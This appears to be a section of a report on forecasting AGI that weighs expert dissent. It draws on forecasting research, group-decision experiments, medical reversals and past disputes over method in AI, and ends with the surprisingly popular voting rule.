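Political forecasting offers evidence about the way dissenters think. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers tens of thousands of forecasts that 284 experts made over about two decades. Many of the questions asked whether something, such as a country's economic growth, would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock used a questionnaire to separate experts who explained most events with one big theory from experts who drew on many. The many-theory experts were better calibrated. The single-theory experts did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialties, where they were too confident in their theory's predictions. They foresaw some surprises that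 others missed, but they also predicted many that never happened. Even the many-theory experts did much worse than formal statistical models.

Tetlock compared styles of thinking, and an expert who relies on a single theory can belong to the majority. Both a skeptic who traces every AI failure to one missing ingredient and an optimist who answers every objection by extending a scaling curve rely on a single theory. His results are a reason to trust both less, but not to favor either camp.

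### What happens to a fact that only one person knows

The economists in these surveys mostly saw the same public data. Dissent is more valuable when the dissenter knows something the others don't, and psychologists have tested how well groups use such knowledge.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. All three candidates had four weaknesses, but Candidate A had eight strengths and each rival had four. When every student read the complete profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read about all four of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, a different two for each student. These groups still held all the facts between them, but only 18% chose A.

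Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because people can see the best choice only when they pool what they know. Stasser and Titus argued that groups miss it because a fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that one person knows, and because people tend to mention facts that support the choice they already favor.

Groups designed to disagree at the start did no better in Stasser and Titus's study, although the researchers had also expected disagreement to help. Of these groups, 12% chose A, against 24% of those designed to agree. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) ran a more careful test, in which 135 groups of three chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best pilot had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each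 member's notes made the best pilot look worse than the others. The researchers asked members for their individual choices, then used the answers to form groups with and without disagreement.

| Members before the discussion | Number of groups | Groups that chose the best pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All preferred the same wrong pilot | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
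| All had the complete information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right. Groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. About 43% of the groups chose the best pilot, whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

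These experiments can't show how often minorities are right, because the researchers decided how many groups would contain a correct dissenter. But even in groups that knew a best answer existed and could win a prize for finding it, the correct dissenter failed to persuade the others 38% of the time. In real disputes, people also have careers and reputations to defend, though dissenters have far more than half an hour to make their case.

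Forecasters should ask dissenters what they know as well as what they predict. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information its members discussed. A skeptic's doubts deserve little extra weight if they rest on facts the majority has already considered. But if they rest on unpublished results from a robotics laboratory, for example, the majority's view does not yet reflect those results, and counting votes would ignore them.

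### How often medicine reverses itself

Forecasts and experiments deal with individual judgments, but the dispute over scaling concerns a whole field. Medicine has the closest thing to a count of how often a field's accepted views fail. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2001 and 2010. Of the 1,344 articles that tested a medical practice, most tested a new one, and only 363 (27%) tested one that doctors already used.

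HospiMedica reported that in 146 of those 363 articles (40.2%), the established practice was no better than a lesser treatment, which the researchers called a reversal. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 (22%) were inconclusive.

Advisory Board (2013) reported that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective, but the true share could be far lower because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. Large trials are expensive, so researchers tend to run them on practices they already doubt, not on ones like setting broken legs. Leading journals may also be keener to publish a surprise than a confirmation.

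The figure is also too high to use as a base rate for expert minorities. The count does not include how many doctors doubted each practice beforehand, so some reversals may have confirmed what most specialists already suspected. Doubters of a treatment also have an easier claim to defend than someone proposing a new theory, since they only need to be right that the treatment doesn't help and don't have to identify what does. The figure does support some wariness of any consensus that has never been rigorously tested, because the conclusive tests of these practices split almost evenly between confirming and reversing them.

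### A dissent that succeeded and one that failed

In 1984 two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, reported finding a previously unknown bacterium in the stomachs of almost all their ulcer patients, and suggested that it might be a cause of the disease. Most specialists blamed stress and excess acid. Marshall and Warren were right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. In 1987 the American virologist Peter Duesberg argued, wrongly, that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS.

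The usual signs of credibility would have favored the wrong dissenter. Duesberg was a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and a leading expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Marshall was still training as a specialist. All the dissenters were persistent, and both Marshall and Duesberg complained that the establishment would not listen. Marshall even drank a culture of the bacteria, which inflamed his stomach but did not give him an ulcer.

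Experiments that tested the two claims were a much better guide. If bacteria cause ulcers, killing them should stop ulcers from coming back. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria but in only 21% of those whose bacteria had gone. The theory that acid alone caused ulcers did not predict this difference. Other groups found similar results, and in 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium.

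Duesberg blamed AIDS on causes other than HIV, chiefly recreational drugs, and in people with hemophilia he blamed their clotting products. British medical records allowed a direct test, because some hemophiliacs had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products and others had used clotting products without catching it. Sarah Darby and colleagues published the comparison in 1995. Among men with severe hemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 died each year before the epidemic. The rate stayed at 8 for men without HIV and rose to 81 for men with it. Duesberg continued to deny that HIV causes AIDS.

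These results weren't available when the two disputes began. In 1984 it was reasonable to suspect that the bacteria merely thrived in stomachs that were already damaged, and a careful observer might have given Marshall and Warren a modest chance of being right. The observer could have asked each side what it expected a decisive study to find, then revised that probability sharply once the study came out. But two cases chosen with hindsight can only suggest that successful predictions distinguish good dissents from bad ones, not show how reliably they do so.

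### Why famous cases cannot give a base rate

People remember Marshall and Warren because they were right, but hardly anyone remembers the doctors who proposed other unorthodox causes of ulcers and were wrong. A book about 20 scientists who defied their colleagues and were right can't establish how often dissenters are right, because the success rate would be 50% if 40 scientists had dissented and 0.5% if 4,000 had.

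A list of dissenters drawn from memory will almost certainly make dissent look too successful, because those who win get into the textbooks and most of those who lose are forgotten. There are exceptions. Some failed dissents become famous as warnings, as Duesberg's did, and some dissenters who were right may have given up before anyone noticed.

The same problem affects attempts to identify which dissenters are likely to be right. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* mentions a New York Times article on the morning habits of 300 "high achievers." Those habits are uninformative without a comparison to people who achieved little, who may get up just as early. Likewise, nearly every vindicated dissenter persisted despite criticism, but so did a great many cranks. A trait is evidence that a dissenter is right only if it is more common among dissenters who proved right than among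 those who proved wrong, so finding such traits requires studying both groups.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing cases before learning how they ended. A historian could take every minority position mentioned in a field's review articles in, say, 1970, and follow each one to the present. Prasad and colleagues did something similar for medical practices. They chose the journal and the decade in advance and counted reaffirmations as well as reversals. Until someone does this for scientific minorities in general, any base rate for how often they turn out right is an assumption.

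### Combine a base rate with a feature of the dissent

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 minority positions (5%) turn out to be right. If a feature, such as independent confirmation of one of the dissenters' surprising predictions, appears in 60% of the right positions and 20% of the wrong ones, then 30 right positions and 190 wrong ones have it. A position with the feature therefore has a 30/220, or about 14%, chance of being right.

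The same calculation is quicker in odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying by three gives 15 to 95, which is again about 14%. The feature has nearly tripled the probability that the dissent is right, but the odds are still more than six to one against it. To bring a dissent from 5% to even odds, a feature would have to be 19 times as common among right positions as among wrong ones.

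The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which is the number that nobody knows.

| Assumed base rate | Probability after a feature three times as common among right dissents |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 40% | 67% |

Several features can add up to a strong case. Starting from 5%, a second feature of the same strength raises the probability to 32%, and a third raises it to 59%. This holds only if the features are independent of one another both among the right positions and among the wrong ones. For instance, a favorable review that only cites an independent confirmation adds nothing to that confirmation.

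A base rate like this is hard to apply to architectural skeptics, partly because they are the majority in some groups, such as the AAAI's respondents. A rule that gave the smaller side a 5% chance of being right would favor the skeptics in that group and the optimists at a company where most of the staff expect to build AGI soon, even though the claim in dispute is the same.

The skeptics' shared claim can also be true in many more ways than any one skeptic's theory. Marshall and Warren had to be right about a particular bacterium, but "scaling will not get there" is true if current designs lack anything essential. Suppose five skeptics each name a different missing ingredient, and each has an independent 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance is higher if the missing ingredient could be one that none of them has thought of.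 A low base rate for new theories is therefore a stronger reason to doubt LeCun's or Marcus's account of what AI needs than to doubt that current designs lack something essential.

### When dissent deserves more weight

A dissenter's skill can matter more than the number of people on the other side. Suppose three people independently answer a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 70% of the time. If the skilled one disagrees with the other two, the odds that the skilled one is right are 9 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%. If one of the other two were right 80% of the time instead of 70%, the majority would be more likely to be right.

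Experiments and medical data fit this reasoning. In a small laboratory test with seven groups, *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* found that weighting each member's answer by confidence gave the correct decision 76.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a plain majority vote. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* notes that a combined decision is worse than the best individual's when people differ substantially in skill, whereas people of similar skill do better together. The theoretical study *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups* likewise says that following a single expert is the best rule only when skill is very unevenly distributed.

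Nearly all of these tests used questions whose answers were known within minutes or months, so people could find out who was skilled. Nobody can yet do that for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A forecaster who uses the conditions below assumes they still hold for a question that may take decades to resolve. The conditions marked as plausible are based on argument or a few historical cases.

| The dissent deserves more weight if | Status | Basis |
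| --- | --- | --- |
| The dissenter has been more accurate than others on similar questions | Tested | Medical diagnosis; earnings forecasts, where Clement and Tse found that bold analysts tended to have better records |
| The dissenter knows relevant facts that the majority has not considered | Tested | Hidden-profile experiments, including those of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues |
| The dissenter is more confident, and confidence has matched accuracy before | Tested on a small scale | Confidence-weighted voting |
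| The dissenter draws on several theories | Tested for experts in general, not for dissenters | Tetlock's political forecasts |
| The dissenter has moved away from the consensus because of new information and does not do so habitually | Partly tested | Clement and Tse on earnings; Clements on habitual contrarians |
| Nobody has put the consensus to a rigorous test | Partly tested | The reversals that Prasad and colleagues counted, in trials that were not a random sample |
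| Independent researchers have confirmed the dissenters' surprising predictions | Plausible | The disputes over ulcers and AIDS |
| Several dissenters reached the same conclusion separately | Plausible | The statistics of correlated errors |
| The dissenter stands to lose money or reputation by dissenting | Plausible | Argument only; failed dissenters often pay a price too |

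## Compare past disputes over method in AI

AI researchers have argued over method since the 1950s, and their disputes resemble the one over scaling more closely than arguments about ulcers or interest rates do. Six of these disputes left enough written record to compare. In each case, whether a camp backed the right method is a separate question from whether it predicted the right date.

### Dreyfus against symbolic AI

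In the late 1950s the leading approach to AI was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs. They made these predictions at a meeting in 1957 and published them in 1958. Simon confirmed this in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email to another academic.

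The RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon were working, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate their research. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that every branch of the field had early successes followed by unexpected difficulties. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, with little success.

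Dreyfus argued that some of these difficulties were permanent. A person betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past results, but will notice if the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program must either check every fact that could matter, which would take forever, or leave some out and sometimes miss the decisive one. He expected computers to do well at logic and checkers, make limited progress in chess and fail at everyday language, which would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort." According to Brey (2001), Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously.

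Dreyfus was right about the date. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, until May 1997, almost 30 years after the deadline. The theorem came about as late, in 1996, when an automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s.

Dreyfus was half right about method. Nobody has managed to capture everyday language in hand-written rules, but language models now handle it on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus demanded a different sort of computer, so his criticism went well beyond the programs of 1965, although some readers defend him as a critic of those programs alone. He did concede that nobody could tell how closely clever programs might approximate human results.

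Experts within AI also misjudged how computers would come to beat strong chess players. In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish champion, bet several of them that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. One of the losers was John McCarthy, another founder of AI. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he had written that master-level play would take more than better search, because programs would have to recognize patterns that correspond to "chess ideas." McCarthy was too optimistic about the date by 11 years and wrong about the method, since the program that finally beat Levy in 1989 did so mostly by searching faster.

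### The perceptron controversy

Symbolic AI had a rival from the start. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two schools, one that relied on logic and studied problem solving, and one that relied on statistics and studied learning. The second school's best-known machine was the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units.

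In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn certain tasks efficiently, or in some cases at all. The simplest example is detecting whether exactly one of two inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1. A single unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. For the unit to output no when both inputs are 0, θ must be at least 0. For it to output yes when only one input is 1, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so no choice of weights can stop the unit from also outputting yes when both inputs are 1.

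One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The extra unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it then subtracts 2 from a total in which each input counts for 1. The output unit therefore receives 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in each.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that neural network researchers knew this before the book appeared, but lacked a good way to train the units in the middle layers. Minsky and Papert's intuition was that networks with more layers would probably be sterile too, but they did not prove it. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that they had mistaken a temporary step for the final design. He also objected to their choice of tasks, one of which was to tell whether a picture contains an odd or even number of dots, which people cannot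 do at a glance either.

The minority had little money to prove its point. An official at the US Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the defense agency ARPA, which backed symbolic AI, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Two of the three main neural network groups had moved to other work before *Perceptrons* came out, and Rosenblatt died in 1971. Olazaran argues that researchers took the book's proofs to apply to all neural networks because symbolic AI already dominated the institutions and the funding. That is probably true, but the minority also had a real technical problem. Paul Werbos described a method for training several layers in 1974 and met resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks. The minority's approach was vindicated in 1986, 17 years after *Perceptrons*, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton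 and Ronald Williams made the method, called backpropagation, famous.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion of AI. He spent two months on it. The council published his survey in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), along with replies by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and others.

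Lighthill approved of specialized automation and of computer models of the brain, but he found general-purpose AI "as remote as ever." He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves per turn, so looking four turns ahead (two per player) means considering about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means considering more than 2 trillion. He argued that programs had succeeded only when people built detailed knowledge of one subject into them.

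Lighthill also reported that some respected scientists had written to him suggesting AI might reach an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He sided with those who thought it unrealistic to expect general learning systems with a large store of knowledge in the 20th century, and he declined to speculate further ahead.

Nobody built such a system by 2000, so Lighthill was right about the date. His specific judgments were less accurate. For example, he wrote that recognizing handwriting by machine "appears completely out of reach," but by the late 1990s neural networks were reading a sizeable share of American bank checks. His view of method also now looks mistaken, because the most general systems of the 2020s learn from enormous amounts of text, and programmers supply little knowledge of any particular subject.

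Sutherland replied that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research into how intelligence is possible, with its own aims. The council nevertheless lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Such influential pessimism can help cause the delay it predicts, although the United States spent far more on AI and did not build a general learning system by 2000 either.

### Statistics against linguistics

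Early machine translation relied on dictionaries and grammar rules. After a demonstration in 1954, the linguist Léon Dostert predicted that computers might translate in important fields within three to five years. In 1966, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the research had produced little of use. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher whom Dreyfus quoted, explained that the field had quickly solved many problems without realizing that they were the easy ones.

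In the 1970s a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek took a different approach to speech recognition, one that needed no theory of grammar. Given a sound recording A, their program looked for the word sequence W with the largest P(A | W) × P(W). The first factor is the probability of hearing that sound if someone said those words, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. The group estimated both from data. "Recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound nearly alike, but the first is far more common in office dictation, so the program would choose it for its higher P(W).

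Many linguists thought the statistical approach to language was a mistake in principle. Noam Chomsky had written in 1969 that the probability of a sentence was an "entirely useless" notion. When Jelinek's colleagues proposed a statistical approach to translation in 1988, a reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science." But statistical methods dominated speech recognition by the late 1980s, and Google switched its translation service to them in the mid-2000s. The minority was right about the method, and language models today estimate the probability of a sequence of words.

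The winning approach then became the orthodoxy. According to the web history *Neuron Makers*, Li Deng, a Microsoft researcher who had spent his career on statistical speech systems, noticed that each year's gains were getting smaller and began to suspect that the architecture was the limit. He invited Hinton to Microsoft in 2009, and they worked together on neural networks for speech. These networks overtook the older systems within a few years, so Deng was right to doubt the leading method of his day.

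### Neural networks from the 1995 bets to ImageNet

Backpropagation disappointed researchers at first. In his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton recalled that most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on it by the late 1990s. They preferred support vector machines, which were easier to use, gave repeatable results and had better theory. Neural networks were still used in credit card fraud detection, in psychologists' models and by a small group of believers.

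In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, made two bets about the disagreement. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added that he would win anyway if he found the theory himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large networks of that kind. Each man lost the bet he had proposed, because there was no such theory in 2000 and people were still using the networks in 2005.

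Hinton thought both had misidentified the obstacle. In his view, computers had been thousands of times too slow and labeled data sets hundreds of times too small. Researchers had also started training with connection weights that were too small, so the signal that corrects errors faded before it reached the early layers. As a lifelong advocate of neural networks, Hinton had an interest in blaming the hardware, but the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, supports him. A network he built with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its design was close to that of the networks Yann LeCun had built in the late 1980s. The largest differences were that it trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs and ran on two fast graphics processors.

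If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold increase takes about 15 years. Someone who knew in 1995 that neural networks needed a thousand times more compute could have predicted their success to within a few years. Nobody knew that number, so even people who believed in neural networks couldn't give a good date.

### From "The Bitter Lesson" to the "wall"

In March 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson," that over 70 years, general methods that exploit growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, had beaten methods based on human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had put a great deal of their own knowledge into the design of the winning networks. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used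 scaling laws for language models, and OpenAI released GPT-3, about a hundred times the size of its predecessor.

At the time, most academic researchers expected that larger models would need new ideas to go much further, and a 2022 survey found that scaling optimists were still outnumbered among language researchers. So the history of AI doesn't favor skeptics merely because they are outnumbered, since the optimists were outnumbered too, and more recently.

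In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall," published in March 2022, Gary Marcus repeated his case for adding symbolic methods and warned that the scaling laws might stop holding. He opened with Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2022.

The article's forecast that progress would soon stall was wrong. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and by late 2026 AI had beaten Chollet's original ARC puzzles and helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. The article was more accurate in predicting that larger models would continue to make things up. Many of the later gains came from reinforcement learning and symbolic tools, and both camps can claim credit for those.

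Two months after the article, Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that in 2029 AI would still fail at three or more of five tasks, which included understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take it. AI's computer-checked proofs suggest that Marcus may be wrong about the mathematics, but his prediction would still hold if AI failed at three of the other four tasks.

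### The six disputes side by side

| Dispute | Majority view | Minority view | Dated prediction | Outcome | Was the minority right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic AI, from 1957 | Rule-based programs will soon match people | Dreyfus: they will stall, and language needs a different kind of computer | Simon and Newell: chess champion by 1967 | Computer beats champion in 1997; language models succeed in the 2020s | Date yes, method half |
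| Perceptrons, from 1969 | Neural networks are a dead end | Rosenblatt and Block: more layers will help | None | Backpropagation trains several layers in 1986 | Method yes, no date given |
| Lighthill report, 1973 | AI researchers: general systems are a realistic goal | Lighthill: not in the 20th century, and only specialized programs work | Lighthill: none by 2000; rivals: 1980s or 2000 | None by 2000; general learning systems in the 2020s | Date yes, method no |
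| Speech and translation, from the 1970s | Computers need linguistic rules | Jelinek: statistics from data are enough | Dostert: translation by 1959 | Statistics lead in speech by the late 1980s, in translation by the mid-2000s | Method yes, no date given |
| Neural networks, from 1995 | Support vector machines have replaced them | Hinton and LeCun: they will work | Jackel: a theory by 2000; Vapnik: no users by 2005 | ImageNet, 2012 | Method yes; Jackel's date no |
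| Scaling, from 2019 | Larger models will soon need new ideas | Sutton and others: more compute will continue to pay | Marcus: failure at three of five tasks in 2029 | Large gains by 2026; AGI undecided | Yes on continued gains; open on AGI |

### Right about the method, wrong about the date

Three minorities clearly backed the right method and then waited a long time. The wait was 17 years from *Perceptrons* to the 1986 work on backpropagation, about 15 years for statistical speech recognition, nearly 20 for statistical translation, and another 17 from the 1995 bets to ImageNet. But except for Jackel, whose bet concerned a theory, these minorities had not named a date, so they can't have been wrong about one. People often draw the lesson that a minority can be right about a method and decades wrong about its date, but these cases support only the part about method.

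The decades-long errors came from people who were confident in their own method, whether or not most of their colleagues agreed. Simon and Newell led the majority when they made a forecast that was off by 30 years. Dostert also had the majority behind him, and his forecast was off by about half a century if Google's statistical translation service counts as fulfilling it. Hinton made his mistake about radiologists four years after winning the argument over neural networks. Dreyfus and Lighthill, who doubted the leading method, were much better at judging dates than at judging what would eventually work.

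This is a reason for scaling optimists to leave room for late dates in their forecasts, even if they are convinced that scaling is the right method. The correction should not be large, because the optimists have recently underestimated progress. Todd found in October 2026 that progress since early 2025 had been faster than most forecasters expected.

These waits can also be used to estimate when AGI would arrive if the skeptics are right. Suppose the missing ingredient already exists in 2026 as a minority approach and takes 15 to 20 years to succeed, as its predecessors did. It would then succeed between 2041 and 2046, toward the end of the range that Sarma and colleagues give for skeptics who expect a few targeted design changes to be enough. But much of the wait for neural networks was for faster computers. At the old pace, computing power took about 15 years to grow a thousandfold, while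 training compute for the largest models now grows that much in a little over four. A minority approach would get that compute only if someone paid for it, so the wait could be a few years to two decades.

### What the winners took from the losers

The other popular lesson is that the winning system uses ideas from the losing side. Game playing is the best example. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and tree search, an old technique of symbolic AI, to examine them. Dreyfus recommended a similar division of work in 1965, with a person finding the interesting part of a chess position and a machine working through the moves. In AlphaGo, a neural network took the person's role.

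Speech recognition also went through a phase in which systems combined neural networks with other methods. Olazaran describes a 1980s system by Teuvo Kohonen in which conventional signal processing prepared the sound, a neural network identified the basic sounds of speech, and symbolic rules corrected the result. The networks that Deng and Hinton promoted also worked at first within the older statistical framework.

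Many of these borrowings did not last. Later speech systems learned to convert sound directly to text, and translation systems dropped most of the components that linguists and statisticians had built. AlphaGo had learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had won in 2016. AlphaGo Zero still used tree search. The network that won the ImageNet contest borrowed almost nothing from support vector machines.

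The pattern fits Sutton's essay better than it fits the usual lesson. The winning system tends to include general techniques such as search, whichever side invented them, while specific human knowledge tends to help for some years and then be dropped. On this evidence, Marcus is more likely to be right that AI will use symbolic tools, such as programming languages and proof checkers, than that it will need hand-written facts and rules.

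The lesson is also too easy to confirm, because any large AI system contains something that some critic once recommended. A forecaster who looks for borrowed ideas will always find them. To test the lesson fairly, a forecaster would specify in advance which borrowed part matters, then remove it and see how much worse the system becomes.

### Why the record is weak evidence

Six cases are very few, and they overlap. Perceptrons, the 1995 bets and scaling are three rounds of one argument over neural networks, involving some of the same people. By the formula for the effective number of experts, five cases whose outcomes have an average correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent ones. The list also consists of disputes that people still remember, which favors minorities that won. Few histories of AI dwell, for example, on Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common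 sense by entering facts by hand. It never produced the general intelligence he hoped for.

The verdicts depend on when they are made. A historian would have judged the advocates of neural networks wrong in 1975, right in 1988, wrong again in 2000 and right in 2012. Vapnik lost his second bet, but in 2005 most machine-learning researchers would still have said his side had won the argument. In a later paper, Olazaran argued that the field rewrote the official history of the perceptron debate after neural networks revived. A verdict on scaling reached in late 2026 could also change.

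People also change what they claim. Papert, who admitted in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* that he was not a neutral observer, wrote in 1988 that more than half of *Perceptrons* consisted of findings in favor of perceptrons. Scaling optimists once talked mainly about larger models and more data, but now also include reinforcement learning and tools. Skeptics who denied that language models could reason now more often say that the models reason unreliably. These changes may be honest responses to evidence, but they let both camps claim they were right all along.

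An expert's success in a past dispute also doesn't settle whether they are right in the current one. Hinton and LeCun both defended neural networks when most of their colleagues had abandoned them. LeCun rejected Chomsky's belief in an inborn capacity for language while he was still a student. *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes him telling the Financial Times in January 2026 that "intelligence really is about learning." He is now one of the best-known skeptics of language models, while Sutskever, who shared the victory in 2012, spent years at OpenAI scaling them up.

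### A rough prior from the record

These disputes still give a forecaster a starting point, but it depends on whether the forecaster counts minorities or critics of a method. Scaling has to be left out because its outcome is what the forecaster is trying to predict. In three of the other five disputes, the minority was clearly right about the method. But architectural skeptics are better described as critics of a method than as a minority, since they are the majority in some groups. Critics who said a method would fall short did worse. Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI, but Minsky and Papert, the linguists and Vapnik were wrong about the methods they dismissed. Lighthill was right for the 20th century but wrong in the long run.

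If k of n cases were successes, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate of the next case's chance of success is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For one success in five, this gives 2/7, or 29%.

| What the forecaster counts | Right | Estimate for the next case | 90% range for the success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minorities, on method | 3 of 5 | 57% | 27% to 85% |
| Critics of a method, Lighthill counted as wrong | 1 of 5 | 29% | 6% to 58% |
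| Critics of a method, Lighthill counted as right | 2 of 5 | 43% | 15% to 73% |

Recoding one case moves the estimate for critics by 14 points. The ranges would be even wider if they accounted for overlap between the cases.

The critics were mostly wrong about limited tasks, such as recognizing speech or labeling photographs, and AGI is a much larger goal. Every method that someone expected to reach human-level intelligence by now has fallen short, which favors the skeptics. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because even if some method eventually reaches AGI, people will have seen only failures before then. The record in 2026 would be the same whether or not scaling was about to succeed.

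Based on this record, a reasonable prior is that architectural skeptics have a little over a one-in-three chance of being right that scaling will not reach AGI, with a range from about 10% to 70%. In the earlier example, optimists gave AGI an 80% chance by a certain year and skeptics gave it 10%. Giving the skeptics a weight of 36% produces a combined forecast of 55%, and raising their weight from 10% to 70% lowers the forecast from 73% to 31%. Neither camp can be ignored given this history, but narrowing the range requires evidence about the present dispute.

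## Ask experts to predict each other's answers

Judging by past disputes, the skeptics' chance of being right is anywhere from about 10% to 70%. A forecaster can't narrow that range by checking who has predicted AGI correctly before, since nobody has. But the forecaster may still be able to tell whether one camp knows something the other doesn't, because people with uncommon knowledge often realize that it is uncommon. The forecaster can ask experts for their own answers and for a meta-prediction, an estimate of how the other respondents will answer. Several methods combine the two to find informed minorities without relying on track records.

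### The Philadelphia question

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because they knew it as a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, which the minority who said no probably knew. A majority vote therefore gives the wrong answer, and so does a vote weighted by confidence, because the two sides were about equally confident.

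The surprisingly popular rule gets the question right by selecting the answer that more people chose than the group predicted.

1. Ask each person for an answer, yes or no.
2. Ask each person what percentage of the others will say yes.
3. Average these predictions over everyone, whichever answer they gave.
4. Compare the average with the actual percentage. If more people said yes than the group predicted, select yes. If fewer did, select no.

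The same research included a question about whether Seattle is the capital of Washington. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) reports that 68% of respondents said yes, but that respondents predicted, on average, that 89% would. The rule selects no because more people gave that answer than the group predicted, and no is correct, since the capital is Olympia. Even the people who said no expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction would be about 89%, for example, if people who said yes expected 95% to say yes and people who said no expected 76%, since 0.68 × 95 + 0.32 × 76 is about 89.

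The rule doesn't automatically favor minorities. Most people correctly say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The yes votes exceeded the predictions, so the rule agreed with the majority.

### Why the rule works

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by treating each person's answer as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose that 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so everyone predicts a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. Someone who is two-thirds sure that it is the capital predicts 2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × 60, or 80%. The average prediction is therefore above 60%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, only 60% say "yes", and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

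The general proof has the same structure. If people's votes carry any information, an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. Anyone unsure of the truth predicts a number between the two, which is too low for the true answer, so the true answer gets more votes than people predict on average.

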